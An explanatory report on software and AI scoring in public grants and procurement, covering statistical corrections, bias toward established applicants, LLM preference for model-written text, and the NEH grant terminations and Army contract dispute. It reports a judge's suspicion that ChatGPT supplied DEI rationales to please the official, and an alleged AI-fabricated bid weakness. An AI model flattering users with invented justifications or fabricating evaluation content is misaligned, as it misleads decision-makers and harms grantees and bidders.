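Officials can also use a validation sample to correct an average. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine machine labels for a large set of N documents with human labels for a much smaller set of n:

corrected average = mean machine label over N documents + mean (human label − machine label) over n checked documents

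The second term estimates how far the software's average is off. If the software flags too many documents, the term is negative and lowers the average. The method works for any software, however inaccurate, but the checked documents must be representative of the whole collection. For example, a ministry that checks only flagged reports would miss the false negatives, so its correction would be wrong.

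The uncertainty of the result depends on how much the human and machine labels differ:

variance = variance of (human − machine) ÷ n + variance of machine labels ÷ N

Survey statisticians have had the same estimator since the 1970s, according to *PPI is the Difference Estimator* (Mozer, 2026). Mozer also points out that the last term disappears when the software has labelled every document the institution wants to know about.

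Suppose the ministry wants to know how many of its 10,000 reports fail to explain spending properly. The software flags 24%. Officials read a random 200 and find a problem in 40 of them, or 20%. In those 200, the software wrongly flagged eight reports and missed two, so it overstated the rate by (8 − 2) ÷ 200, or 3 percentage points. The corrected estimate for all the reports is therefore 21%, plus or minus about 3 points. The 200 human labels alone would have given 20%, plus or minus about 5.5 points. To reach the same precision without the software, officials would have had to read about 650 reports.

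The saving depends on the software's accuracy. If the software had made 30 errors in the 200 reports instead of 10, the margin of error would be about 5 points, barely smaller than with the human labels alone.

The method helps much less when officials check few documents. In the example, the software is wrong on 5% of reports. If officials checked only 20, they would find no errors about 36% of the time. The correction and the estimated variance of the differences would then both be zero, and the ministry would be left with the uncorrected average and a misleadingly narrow range around it.

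A later version of the method, PPI++, gives the machine labels less weight when they agree poorly with the human ones, but it has to estimate that agreement from the same few checked documents. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that, for normally distributed data, the machine labels then reduce the error only if their correlation with the human labels is above 1/√(n − 2), where n is the number of checked documents. This threshold, below which the machine labels increase the error, is 0.5 with six checked documents and 0.24 with 20. Many tools could meet the second threshold, so the method can be useful for small samples, but an institution needs some reason to believe that its own tool meets the threshold.

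The intervals can be unreliable even if the labels are good. In a test on protein data with a correlation of 0.81 and 20 checked cases, PPI++ gave narrower intervals than human labels alone, but they contained the true value only 87% of the time. Splitting the sample, with one half used to set the weight and the other to make the estimate, made the intervals about as reliable as those from human labels alone. But for normally distributed data, splitting also raises the correlation needed with 20 checks from 0.24 to 0.35. Eyre and Madras (2024), in *Regression for the Mean*, also found that PPI++ can do worse than human labels alone when there are very few labels. They note that earlier research had assumed at least 50 labels and usually more than 200.

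### Correct averages and wrong individual scores

The ministry's corrected estimate implies that about 2,100 of the 10,000 reports have a problem. The software flagged 2,400. Going by the sample, about 400 of those flags are wrong and the software missed about 100 other reports. The correction gives the right total but does not show which 400 flags to remove or which 100 reports to add. If the ministry withheld money from every charity with a flagged report, it would penalize charities for about 400 sound reports, even if its corrected estimate was accurate.

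The same software can be useful for research and unsuitable for decisions about individuals. *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (2026) shows that predictions that are only modestly accurate for individuals can still improve a survey average if people's actual answers are used to correct it. In *More power to you*, Mozer and Miratrix (2023) use the same principle to estimate the effect of a teaching programme from students' essays, and their estimate can be unbiased even if the scores for individual essays are not. They also warn that inaccurate or biased scoring could have serious consequences for individual students if it replaced human coding.

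A correction that is accurate on average can still distort comparisons between groups. Suppose a ministry's software flags 10 percentage points too many reports from small charities and the right number from large ones, and half of the checked reports come from each group. A single correction subtracts 5 points from both groups' rates, so small charities still look 10 points worse than they should compared with large ones. Mozer shows that checking more documents does not reduce this error. The ministry has to estimate a separate correction for each group, which requires enough checked documents in each.

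The problem is most severe when every organisation is its own group. *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research* (Emmenegger, Stahler and Podimata, 2026) studies how to make many related estimates with only a few human labels for each. Applying the same correction to all of them gives biased results when the machine's errors differ from one estimate to another. The paper's method uses the other cases to learn how machine labels generally relate to human labels, then corrects the result with human labels from the case being estimated. An institution that used it to estimate one charity's average would still need people to read some of that charity's documents.

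### Pooling, more text and ranges

One way to reduce extreme scores from small organisations is to pool them towards the group average. Wainer mentions the principle as Kelley's equation, by which the best estimate of a true value lies between the observed value and the group's mean. A simple version for flag rates is:

pooled rate = (flagged documents + C × group rate) ÷ (documents + C)

The constant C determines how much weight the group rate gets. With a group rate of 10% and C = 20, the estimated rate for a charity with two flags in five documents falls from 40% to 16%, while the estimate for one with 40 flags in 100 documents falls only to 35%. Pooling makes the estimates more accurate overall. If true rates vary between charities with a standard deviation of 6.5 percentage points, as C = 20 implies, the typical error for a charity with five documents falls from about 13 points to 6.

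Pooling gives misleading rates for organisations that really are unusual. A charity with five documents and a true rate of 40% would get a pooled rate of 16% on average. Even if the software flagged all five documents, the pooled rate would be 28%, so no charity of that size could cross a 30% cut-off. In grant-making, pooling would hold back an excellent newcomer because of how other newcomers performed. The result also depends on which group the institution chooses, and estimating C takes many organisations, so a council with five bids cannot do it.

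Collecting more text avoids judging an applicant by its group, but a new organisation may have no more text to give. Preparing extra documents is a relatively greater burden for a small applicant than for a large one, and older documents may describe staff and projects the applicant no longer has. If the same person writes everything and the correlation between documents is 0.5, any number of them provides less information than two independent ones. A site visit or a check of deliveries would probably add more than another report by the same author.

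An institution could also report ranges instead of ranks. Ranges show the uncertainty, but somebody still has to decide which charities to audit. The ministry could audit only those whose Wilson interval lies entirely above 30%. If a charity has five documents, at least four must be flagged to meet this rule. The table compares the rule with the other two for such a charity.

| Rule for an audit | Chance of an audit if the true flag rate is 10% | Chance of an audit if the true flag rate is 40% |
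|---|---|---|
| Observed rate above 30% | 8% | 66% |
| Lower end of Wilson interval above 30% | 0.05% | 9% |
| Pooled rate above 30%, with C = 20 | 0% | 0% |

The stricter rules protect ordinary small charities almost completely, but they also miss most or all of the small charities with a high rate. In a grant competition, a funder that relied on the lower end of the interval would turn away an excellent applicant with a short record, because a few good documents cannot rule out that the applicant is mediocre. The funder could instead have a person read the documents closely whenever the interval includes the cut-off. That would be fairer to unusual applicants, but it would save staff much less reading, because most applicants with few documents would have an interval that includes the cut-off.

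## How errors and incentives can favour parties that are already strong

Small organisations get noisier scores because they have fewer documents, but noise can raise a score as easily as lower it. Other errors mostly help organisations that already have money, staff and a reputation. These errors come from power asymmetry, which means that some parties are better able than others to set criteria, produce favourable documents, withstand errors or contest results. For example, a cleaning company with forty contracts can survive losing one because of a wrong score, while a firm with four employees may have to close after such a loss.

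### Who defines the criterion

A council might ask for software that gives bids higher scores for describing a "quality management system". A large cleaning company has a department with that name and several pages of text about it. The owner of a small firm may do the same job by inspecting every school herself each week, but she is unlikely to use the phrase. If the council asked its current supplier for advice on the specification, the wording may even come from that supplier's documents.

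Sometimes the software vendor has already chosen the criterion. In *Fairness Theatre*, McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in colleges that buy systems to predict which students are at risk of dropping out. The vendor decides which data to use and what counts as success, and the college can usually adjust only the resulting scores. The researchers used 168,550 student records from a college in Ontario to test six ways to make such scores fairer within the limits a purchase contract would impose. Two of the six helped groups that already had an advantage, because these methods used a group's size to decide whether it was disadvantaged.

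The researchers used their own model and simulated the contract limits, so they did not measure how often this happens in procurement. Still, a public body that cannot influence the criterion may be unable to correct the scores afterwards, and may help the wrong bidders if it tries.

### Who has more and better documents

An established company can reuse old bids, case studies and certificates, and may employ full-time bid writers, while a new firm has to start from scratch. If software gives points for each topic a bid covers, these resources help the established company score higher even when its service is no better.

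Good documents are also weak evidence of good conduct, because organisations write them to persuade. Public bodies face this problem when they buy AI. In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) examined 39 fact sheets in which vendors described AI systems for American local governments, and interviewed 19 vendors and officials. The fact sheets follow a form with 23 open questions from the GovAI Coalition, a group of state and local governments.

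The vendors' answers were generally relevant and coherent. On a three-point scale, 16 of the 39 fact sheets got the top mark for explaining the system's purpose and limits. But 22 got the lowest mark for information about training data, and 21 included no performance results, although 18 of those mentioned a performance measure. Vendors said in interviews that they wanted to stand out from competitors and reach more customers, and the coalition encourages this with a searchable public register of completed forms.

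Software that checks whether an answer is fluent and on topic would probably rate many of these fact sheets highly. Vendors also worried about legal risk and about helping competitors, so gaps in a fact sheet do not prove that the product is bad. A document's claims and omissions may both reflect the writer's incentives more than the product. Kuehnert and colleagues recommend using the forms to start a conversation, then following up with testing or outside evaluation. Two of the vendors they interviewed worked on software for evaluating proposals, so a council may have to rely on this kind of document even when choosing the tool that will evaluate its bids.

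### Who can write for the tool

Applicants who know what raises a score can tailor their text to it. They can repeat terms from the call if a keyword tool scores the text, and if a language model does, they may only need to have another language model rewrite it.

Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, tested this with 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films. Each item had two descriptions, one written by a person and one by a language model. They asked a model which product to buy, which paper to include in a literature review or which film to recommend, and repeated each question with the two texts in the opposite order. They also asked people to choose, without telling them who had written each text. The table shows the percentage of choices that went to the model-written text.

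| Item | GPT-4's text, chosen by models | GPT-4's text, chosen by people | GPT-3.5's text, chosen by models | GPT-3.5's text, chosen by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | 89% | 36% | 66% | 29% |
| Papers | 78% | 61% | 60% | 49% |
| Films | 70% | 58% | 56% | 57% |

If model-written text were simply better, people should have chosen it about as often as the models did. The gap between people and models is very large for products, even though the model wrote its description from a list of features taken from the human-written one. The human figures are preliminary because they come from only 13 research assistants, six for each type of item. None of the items was a bid or grant proposal, but the paper abstracts are fairly similar to a research outline.

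An applicant does not seem to need the funder's model to gain an advantage. In *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, Żatuchin (2026) reanalysed 21,828 of these choices to see whether models favoured their own text over other models' text. The estimated advantage for their own text was 1.9 percentage points (95% interval −0.8 to 4.6), so a small effect remains possible. By contrast, every model chose GPT-4's product descriptions over human-written ones at least 77% of the time. One model-written proposal could therefore do well with many funders' tools.

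The order of the texts also mattered. In the runs where Żatuchin could check this, the typical model chose by position for about 40% of items, regardless of who had written the text. A council that compares bids in pairs and always puts the current supplier first could help or harm that supplier by accident, so it should run each comparison in both orders.

Research on hiring suggests how this preference could affect a shortlist. Xu, Li and Jiang, in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, had several models rewrite 2,245 résumés that people had written before generative AI became common. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, candidates who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to reach the shortlist than equally qualified candidates with human-written résumés. When models compared their own text with another model's, DeepSeek-V3 favoured its own, while GPT-4o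 showed no consistent preference.

It is not clear why models prefer AI-written text. Yu (2025), in *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems*, points out that nobody told the models who had written each text, so they may not have been responding to AI authorship. Applicants who write without AI help lose out either way, but the cause affects which remedy will work. Xu and colleagues told models to ignore where a résumé came from, or combined their votes with those of smaller models. These steps reduced the preference for a model's own text over human text by 17% to 63%, but much of it remained.

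*Evaluating LLM-Based Grant Proposal Review via Structured Perturbations* (2026) notes that funders increasingly let applicants use AI for structure and language editing. Small bidders can use chatbots for this too, but a large bidder can also buy the council's scoring software and revise a draft until the score stops rising. A company that bids fifty times a year also has fifty results to learn from, while a small firm may have one.

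### Whose language the tool reads well

The synonyms missing from a keyword list are often the ones newcomers use, because officials and experienced applicants tend to share a vocabulary. A community group might propose to "stop old people round here getting lonely" when the call asks for work on "social isolation among older adults". A language model would probably recognise the match, but might still score the plainer wording lower for quality.

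There is little direct evidence on how much this matters for bids and proposals. Laurito and colleagues think model-written text may do well partly because it lacks signs of the writer's race, class or nationality. Their experiments could not separate this effect from a general preference for the way models write.

Translation can help applicants who write in another language, but it can also change what the software is scoring. Sandström and Thelwall (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?*, used models to score 142 applications from 1994 for Swedish medical fellowships. A model first translated the applications written in Swedish into English. The researchers told it to keep the original structure, because it might otherwise have improved the applicants' writing, and a bilingual researcher checked every translation. A funder that skipped these precautions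 might compare polished translations with clumsy English originals, putting applicants who struggled to write in English at a disadvantage.

Neither study compared native with non-native writers, or standard English with a dialect, so the size and even the direction of this bias in grant-making are uncertain.

### Whose past success supplied the data

If most past winners came from large universities, a classifier trained on past awards can learn to treat features typical of large universities' proposals as signs of quality. Language models can pick up similar associations from general text. The clearest experiments come from academic peer review, where researchers can change the author's affiliation without changing the rest of the paper.

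Howell, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Prestige over merit*, gave GPT-4o-mini ten papers from a leading journal and attributed them to 40 invented authors at Harvard, Stanford or one of two less prestigious public universities in the same states. They repeated every combination 50 times with five prompts and collected 402,500 responses. The model scored papers from the less prestigious universities about 1% lower as editor and 0.6% lower as reviewer. The share it recommended rejecting rose from 6.7% to 7.2%, a difference that was only just statistically significant.

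These effects are small, but few of the papers were close to rejection. *Justice in Judgment* (Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on a more realistic mix of 252 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference, half of them rejected. Most ratings stayed the same whichever university was on the paper, but when they differed, the higher-ranked university got the better rating more often with every model. For rejected papers, GPT-4o mini gave the higher-ranked university a better rating in 15.6% of comparisons and a worse one in 6.9%. All the models also gave higher ratings more often to an author with 100 major publications than to one with none.

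Some decisions changed as a result. One model, QwQ 32B, would have accepted 21.4% of the rejected papers if they came from a higher-ranked university and 17.5% if they came from a lower-ranked one. It would have rejected 3.2% of the accepted papers if they came from a higher-ranked university and 7.9% if they came from a lower-ranked one. A funder with a fixed budget that favoured some applicants in this way would have to turn down others.

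To look for the cause, Howell and colleagues asked another OpenAI model to invent CVs for the same authors. The invented CVs listed tenure (a permanent academic post) far more often for authors at the prestigious universities, although tenure is actually more common at less research-intensive institutions. The model had apparently learned to link prestige with success in general, even where the link is false.

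Howell and colleagues recommend hiding names and affiliations, since software processes only the text it receives. But GPT-4o-mini identified who had really written six of their ten papers until the researchers changed the titles and abstracts. Its training data probably included press coverage and earlier versions of the papers. Well-known researchers are probably the easiest to recognise, so they may keep some of their advantage even when the funder removes their names.

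A funder may also have good reasons to look at the institution, for example to check that it has the right laboratory. The funder can assess this separately, so that a famous name does not also raise the score for the idea.

### A feedback example over three funding rounds

An early advantage can grow if an award pays for something that raises the next score. Suppose two charities with equally good projects compete for one grant in each of three rounds. The software scores each bid on the project and the writing, with a random error that has a standard deviation of five points. Both charities write equally well at first, so chance decides the first round. The winner spends part of the grant on a bid writer, who adds three points to its later scores, and each further win adds another three.

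The difference between two scores with independent errors has a standard deviation of 5 × √2, or about 7.1 points. If L is a charity's lead from better writing, and Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution below a value, then:

chance of winning = Φ(L ÷ 7.1)

| Round | Lead of a charity that has won every earlier round | Its chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points | 50% |
| 2 | 3 points | 66% |
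| 3 | 6 points | 80% |

One of the two charities therefore wins all three rounds about 53% of the time. Without the bid writer's effect, this would happen 25% of the time. After losing twice, the other charity needs a project that is six points better to have an even chance.

A more consistent tool would make the problem worse. If the random error fell to 2.5 points, the same charity would win all three rounds 77% of the time, because random error would cancel out its lead less often.

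The example assumes that the losing charity keeps applying but never improves, that the benefits of better writing last and add up, and that better writing raises the score without improving the work. If a second bid writer adds nothing, the 53% falls to 44%. If a free tool lets the losing charity write just as well, it falls back to 25%. A funder could also break the loop by giving no points for writing, or weaken it by drawing lots among applicants with similar scores. If the winner spends the money on better staff, its projects may improve, and it would then deserve at least part of its higher score.

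These explanations are hard to separate in practice. *Gender and Discipline Shape Length, Content and Tone of Grant Peer Review* (2025) cites an analysis of applicants to the Dutch national research funder. Those just above the funding threshold received more than twice as much funding in later years as those just below it. The two groups were probably similar to begin with, so winning itself seems to have mattered. We cannot tell from this figure whether the winners later had better research, a better reputation or better-written proposals. These decisions came from peer review, so this kind of loop can exist without any software.

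### Human bias and cheap writing tools

Software could still treat newcomers better than human evaluators do. In 1997, Wennerås and Wold studied the Swedish applications that Sandström and Thelwall used and found that women had to be substantially more productive than men to get comparable scores. Howell and colleagues cite a randomised trial at a leading economics journal in which hiding authors' identities reduced acceptance rates for authors from top-ranked institutions. They also cite an analysis of 145 journals that found no systematic disadvantage for women, so the evidence on gender is more mixed.

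People also disagree a lot about the same proposal. In *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models*, Thelwall, Pride and colleagues (2026) had six models score 2,267 applications to two UK research councils. On a scale where 1 means two sets of scores rank the proposals in the same order and 0 means the rankings are unrelated, pairs of human reviewers averaged 0.24, and the best model averaged 0.19 with individual reviewers. If the reviewers' average score is correct, the model would pick the better of two proposals 57% to 61% of the time. This is only a little better than tossing a coin, and the figures suggest that a single human reviewer would not do much better than the model. The study did not compare established applicants with newcomers.

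Cheap writing tools may help small bidders more than large ones, because large bidders already have professional writers. A firm that cannot afford a bid consultant can now get a fluent draft for very little. Xu and colleagues cite research in which software that helped people write their résumés increased hiring. Laurito and colleagues worry about people who cannot or will not pay for the best models, and call the price of access a "gate tax". For most firms that price is probably small compared with a consultant's fee, but people who prefer to write for themselves would still be at a disadvantage.

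If nearly everyone submits a fluent proposal, writing quality will no longer help funders choose. Funders may then give more weight to past awards and reputation, which would again favour established applicants.

### How to test whether a tool widens the gap

A funder should compare the tool with the process it would replace, using the same proposals from established and new applicants. Suppose the funder has 100 past proposals from each group and money for 40. The usual reviewers choose 26 from established applicants and 14 from new ones, a gap of 12 percentage points. The tool chooses 29 and 11, which widens the gap to 18 points. With so few proposals, a shift of three awards could easily be chance, so the funder would need to repeat the comparison on several funding calls before relying on the result.

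It should compare selections, because the two sets of scores may be distributed differently. In the UK study, the models gave higher scores than the reviewers did, and the best model's scores were much closer together.

Some of the gap may reflect real differences in quality. To check, the funder can ask a separate panel to assess all 200 proposals carefully, with names removed and enough time. If this panel chooses 24 established and 16 new applicants, its gap is eight, and both the usual process and the tool favour established applicants more than the panel does. The panel can also be wrong, but its choices are a better benchmark than the old decisions.

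To find the cause, the funder can change one feature of a proposal at a time. It can swap the affiliation, have a model rewrite the text without changing the facts, or put the same plan into a non-native writer's English. It should give these versions to human reviewers as well as to the tool, with each reviewer seeing only one version of a proposal. Howell and colleagues did not include human reviewers, so they could not tell whether the model's bias was larger or smaller than human bias. They name this comparison as the next step.

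A test on old proposals can show only how the tool treats applicants who did not know about it. Thelwall and colleagues warn that applicants may start to write for the AI instead of for experts. The funder therefore needs to repeat the test after a round or two of use, and to check whether new applicants have stopped applying.

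## When a machine's flag becomes the decision, and what the law requires

A noisy or biased score harms an organisation only when somebody acts on it. In April 2025, US officials acted on machine labels when they terminated more than 1,400 grants, worth over $100 million, from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a federal agency that funds scholars, museums and archives. Grantees sued, and the lawsuit produced spreadsheets, emails and sworn testimony about the decision. In *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* (2026), Judge Colleen McMahon used this evidence to reconstruct how officials turned one-line answers from ChatGPT into reasons to cancel grants.

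### How officials chose the grants

The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) awards grants slowly. Outside experts review a proposal, staff make a recommendation, and a council with 26 appointed private citizens advises the chair, who decides. The agency had rarely terminated a grant. Adam Wolfson, a senior official who had worked there for about twenty years, could recall only a couple of terminations, and those he remembered involved grantees who had broken the terms of their grants.

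In January 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to end funding for diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), environmental justice and "gender ideology". Staff at the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) then did the first review of grants awarded since January 2021, rating each one's connection to these subjects as low, medium, high or not applicable. Michael McDonald, the acting chair, testified that they did this to identify grants for possible termination.

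Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh of DOGE, the cost-cutting group behind the Veterans Affairs contract tool, applied the second. Both were in their twenties, and neither had worked with grants or reviewed humanities projects. Before they first met NEH's leaders on 12 March, Fox had searched the grant descriptions for words such as "tribal", "immigrants", "equality", "melting pot" and "gay". He sorted the results into "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants", and later admitted these labels were subjective.

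Some keywords on the list picked out projects that NEH was supposed to fund, which is an unusual validity error. Congress had told the agency to support work on the culture of minority and tribal communities. The list was also one-sided. Constitutional Accountability Center's *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald*, a case page by a legal advocacy group, points out that nobody ran similar searches for "white", "Caucasian" or "heterosexual".

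Fox then turned to grants that the staff had rated not applicable. He gave ChatGPT the short description of each one and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" The answer had to begin with yes or no, give an explanation, and stay under 120 characters, or about twenty words.

This prompt shared several faults with the Veterans Affairs prompt. Fox did not define DEI, and he admitted that he was unsure how ChatGPT understood the term. The words "at all" set a very low threshold, since almost any history project relates in some way to a group of people. The prompt also gave the model no option to answer that a description was too short to judge.

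ChatGPT's answers were often absurd. It flagged a history of how the plastics industry lobbied American cities, with an explanation that only summarised the project and added "#DEI". It flagged an edition of the surviving laws of ancient Rome because the work "contributes to understanding Roman history and law". It also flagged a whaling museum's new pavilion after the museum described its planned exhibition as "inclusive".

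McMahon suspects that ChatGPT inferred from the repeated requests that Fox wanted reasons to cancel grants, and supplied them to please him. That is possible, but the opinion cites no test of it. The wording of the prompt alone could explain many of the answers. Running the same descriptions through a prompt that defined DEI and left out "at all" would have helped to tell the two explanations apart.

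Fox and Cavanaugh were the people who could have caught these mistakes. Cavanaugh testified that they looked at each grant's description, its size and how much money was left. They did not open the applications, the NEH staff's review materials or the projects' websites. Cavanaugh thought the descriptions were thorough enough.

McDonald knew the field better. He received a spreadsheet with a yes-or-no column and a "DEI Rationale" for each grant, but nobody told him that ChatGPT had written rationales. He found some of them inadequate anyway. On 1 April he wrote to Fox that there was no justification for cancelling a project if the rationale showed no DEI component, but in the same email he conceded, "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his recommendation.

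Most of the terminations went out on 2 April, three weeks after the first meeting. Fox sent the notices from an address outside NEH, over McDonald's typed signature. Nobody involved could have carried out a substantive review, because McDonald, who was competent to review the grants, had no power to save them, and Fox and Cavanaugh, who did, lacked both the evidence and the competence.

### What the chatbot contributed

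Officials had settled much of the decision to cancel the grants before ChatGPT produced its answers. On 12 March, Cavanaugh sent McDonald a list of 1,295 grants awarded under President Biden, with about $322 million still unspent. McDonald testified that the aim was to start again with "a clean slate". Wolfson said Fox and Cavanaugh made it clear that they were also targeting grants that simply did not fit the new administration's priorities.

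The final lists had about 1,477 grants to cancel, and only about 40 grants from the Biden years survived, a termination rate of roughly 97%. At that rate, the tool cannot have done much to separate grants to cancel from grants to keep.

ChatGPT probably mainly supplied reasons for terminating grants. When the staff had rated a grant not applicable, its answer could be the only reason on the list for ending that particular project. A yes helped to justify a termination, but given how Fox and Cavanaugh responded to McDonald's email, grants may not have been protected even when ChatGPT answered no. McMahon found no case in which Fox disagreed with one of ChatGPT's DEI rationales and kept the grant.

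The opinion does not establish how many grants would have survived without ChatGPT. In one passage Fox uses it on the grants rated not applicable, but in another he enters each grant's description into it.

The letters to grantees mentioned none of this. They cited the agency's priorities and the President's agenda, and claimed that each grant "materially fails to comply" with its terms, although DOGE had made no such finding about individual grantees. Because the letters didn't mention the DEI labels, scholars could not dispute them. The government first gave the court 27 documents as the record of the decision, and none of them described the keyword searches or the use of AI. That information was among about 3,700 further documents that the government produced after McMahon ordered it to complete the record.

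### What the court decided

McMahon ruled for the grantees on three grounds, the first of which was free speech. A government may pay people to spread its own message, but she found that NEH grants support the speech of private authors and institutions. The First Amendment bars officials from withdrawing such support because they dislike the views expressed.

The second ground was equal protection under the Fifth Amendment. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary, *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, the terminations used explicit classifications such as race, sex, religion and national origin, and the court found no rational relation to a legitimate government interest.

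The third was that DOGE lacked statutory authority. Congress gave power over NEH's grants to the agency's chair and none to DOGE. The President's orders assigned DOGE an advisory role, but McMahon concluded that it had made the decisions and called McDonald's signature a "fig leaf".

The government argued that any classification by viewpoint was ChatGPT's doing, not its own. McMahon answered that "ChatGPT was the Government's chosen instrument". DOGE had selected the tool, written the question and adopted the answers, and there was no evidence that anyone had meaningfully checked whether they made sense. She compared the argument to that of a lawyer who files a brief with invented citations and blames the software.

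Fox's testimony also undermined the defence. He agreed with the label on a documentary about Jewish women's slave labour during the Holocaust, saying the film was inherently related to DEI because it concerned marginalised female voices.

The ruling does not prohibit public bodies from using AI. All three grounds would have applied even if Fox had read every application and written every reason himself. McMahon did not decide the grantees' claim under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), which allows courts to set aside arbitrary decisions by federal agencies. She would most naturally have decided under that claim whether a twenty-word chatbot answer is an adequate basis for ending a grant. The opinion would not settle a case in which an official with proper authority relied on such an answer to apply a lawful criterion.

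### The appeals

McMahon ordered the government to rescind the terminations and barred it from giving the money to anyone else. The government appealed to the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, on 6 July 2026, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. The Constitutional Accountability Center describes the appeal as still under consideration. ACLS's *federal judge rules to restore national endowment of the arts funding* (2026) mentions a separate appeal by the scholarly associations, which concerns closed NEH offices and programmes rather than the terminated grants.

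In a related case, researchers at the University of California lost federal grants, and their lawyers say agencies searched applications for words such as "diversity" and "climate change". The Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, found that ending the grants probably violated the First Amendment, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the government's appeal, as CBS News' *Supreme Court rejects case on Trump's bid to cut research grants* reports.

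That refusal is not a ruling on who was right, and the Second Circuit does not have to follow the Ninth, so the government's main argument is still open. Mint's *Trump Rejected by Supreme Court in Bid to End ‘DEI’ Grants* quotes John Sauer, the government's top courtroom lawyer, arguing that a government may promote the viewpoints it favours, including by funding private bodies. The Ninth Circuit answered that refusing to fund a programme at all is different from rejecting particular applicants for their views. Neither argument depends on whether a person or a machine identified the views.

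### Independent judgement in federal procurement

US procurement rules address more directly how an official reaches a decision. In many larger federal competitions, a team evaluates the bids and a single official, the source selection authority (SSA), chooses the winner. Section 15.308 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the main rulebook for federal purchasing, allows the SSA to use other people's reports, but the choice "shall represent the SSA's independent judgment". The SSA must also document the reasons for the choice, including any trade-off between quality and price.

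Courts have worked out roughly how far an official may rely on reports by human evaluators. Tillipman's *Abdicated Judgment* collects several of the decisions. The official may adopt the evaluation team's analysis without repeating it or recording every detail, but must add an independent rationale. Restating each bid's strengths and weaknesses is not enough. Suppose one bid to maintain a radar site costs $2 million more than another and promises repairs in four hours instead of twelve. To choose it, the official has to explain why faster repairs are worth the extra $2 million at that site.

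Software can also write that explanation. Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, imagines an official with too few staff and a tight deadline whose AI tool rates the proposals, drafts the comparison and recommends a winner. The official reads the tool's fifty-page report, sees no obvious error and signs it. The file then contains ratings, tables and detailed narratives, everything a court would normally look for, but nobody in the agency has decided which differences between the bids matter. She calls this the "documentation paradox", because the record gets longer but contains less reasoning.

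Tillipman accepts that officials have always signed reports they did not write, and says courts do not need to know every step of anyone's thinking. But she argues that an official can ask a human evaluator to explain or reconsider a rating. With a commercial AI tool, the agency may have neither the technical means nor the contractual right to find out how the tool weighed the proposals. The agency might then explain the result for the first time in court, using reasons put together afterwards to defend something nobody had understood.

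Tillipman's argument about the risk is persuasive, but it is a prediction. The decisions she cites concern human evaluation teams, and she names no award that a court overturned because an AI tool wrote the evaluation. Human evaluators also sometimes choose a winner first and find reasons later. Her remedy is modest, since an official who personally works through the trade-off and ties it to the criteria in the call for bids could probably still use a tool's summary without breaking the rule.

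The government began a complete rewrite of the Federal Acquisition Regulation in 2025, and agencies have adopted the new text part by part. A bidder has to check which version governs an award, because the section number and wording may differ from those Tillipman quotes. Her broader argument does not depend on one section, because the statute on bid disputes applies the Administrative Procedure Act's test to contract awards. That test requires an agency to show a rational connection between the facts and its choice.

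### Trax's challenge to the Army

A current lawsuit may test these ideas. The Army awarded Southwest Range Services a contract worth roughly $450 million for support services at White Sands Missile Range, a weapons test site in New Mexico. Trax International, a losing bidder, protested to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the congressional audit office, which also hears bid disputes. The GAO denied the protest in May. Trax sued in the US Court of Federal Claims in late July and asked it to order a new evaluation.

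Trax alleges that the Army used an AI tool whose fabrications made Trax's bid look weaker than its rival's. According to Washington Technology's *Contractor alleges Army inappropriately used AI to make $450M contract award*, the complaint calls one weakness a "classic AI hallucination" with invented references to Trax's proposal, and says nobody on the evaluation board checked them. The Army declined to comment.

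The Army reportedly conceded that the record does not support this weakness. Washington Technology presents the concession as fact, but Defense One's *Did AI blow a $450M Army contract decision?* attributes it to the lawsuit, so it is safer to treat it as Trax's claim. Even if the Army did concede the error, that would not show what caused it, because a tired evaluator who confuses two proposals can also cite a passage that does not exist. Trax says the Army's records do not show whether a person or a tool identified the strengths of the winning bid.

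Trax may be able to make part of its case without proving that AI was involved. An agency must evaluate what a bid contains, so an invented weakness is a mistake whether a person or software invented it. But to win a bid protest, the bidder must also show that the mistake could have affected the outcome.

Trax bases its answer on price. Southwest's bid cost $29.4 million more, or about 7% more than Trax's if Southwest's full price was $450 million. The Army could pay that premium only if it judged the better proposal to be worth the money. Without the disputed weakness, the gap in quality shrinks but the premium stays the same, so Trax argues that there is a "reasonable possibility" of a different award. That is plausible, but it depends on how else the two bids differed. If Southwest had several important strengths that Trax lacked, the Army might reasonably have paid the premium anyway.

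The origin of the weakness matters more for independent judgement. If a tool invented it, and the evaluators and then the deciding official passed it on unread, the error would be evidence that nobody had assessed that part of the bid, and would cast doubt on the rest of the evaluation. Neither Washington Technology nor Defense One reports a ruling on these claims.

In an earlier protest, another contractor, Salient CRGT, alleged that part of the Defense Department had used AI instead of employees to evaluate bids. The GAO treated the allegation as abandoned and dismissed it in a decision dated 5 January 2026, so it did not decide whether the allegation was true or whether the practice would have been lawful.

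### The White House rules for high-impact AI

Bidders have trouble proving such claims partly because they often do not know whether an agency used AI. Rules from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) should help. OMB memorandum M-25-21 of 3 April 2025 classes an AI use as high-impact if the output is a principal basis for a decision that has legal, binding or otherwise significant effects on individuals or organisations in areas such as civil rights or access to government programmes.

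Agencies had a year to put minimum practices in place for these uses. They must test the system before using it, assess its likely impact and keep monitoring it. They must also train its operators, provide human oversight and give those affected a way to appeal. These duties would have ruled out much of what happened at NEH, but OMB issued the memorandum only as the last termination notices were going out.

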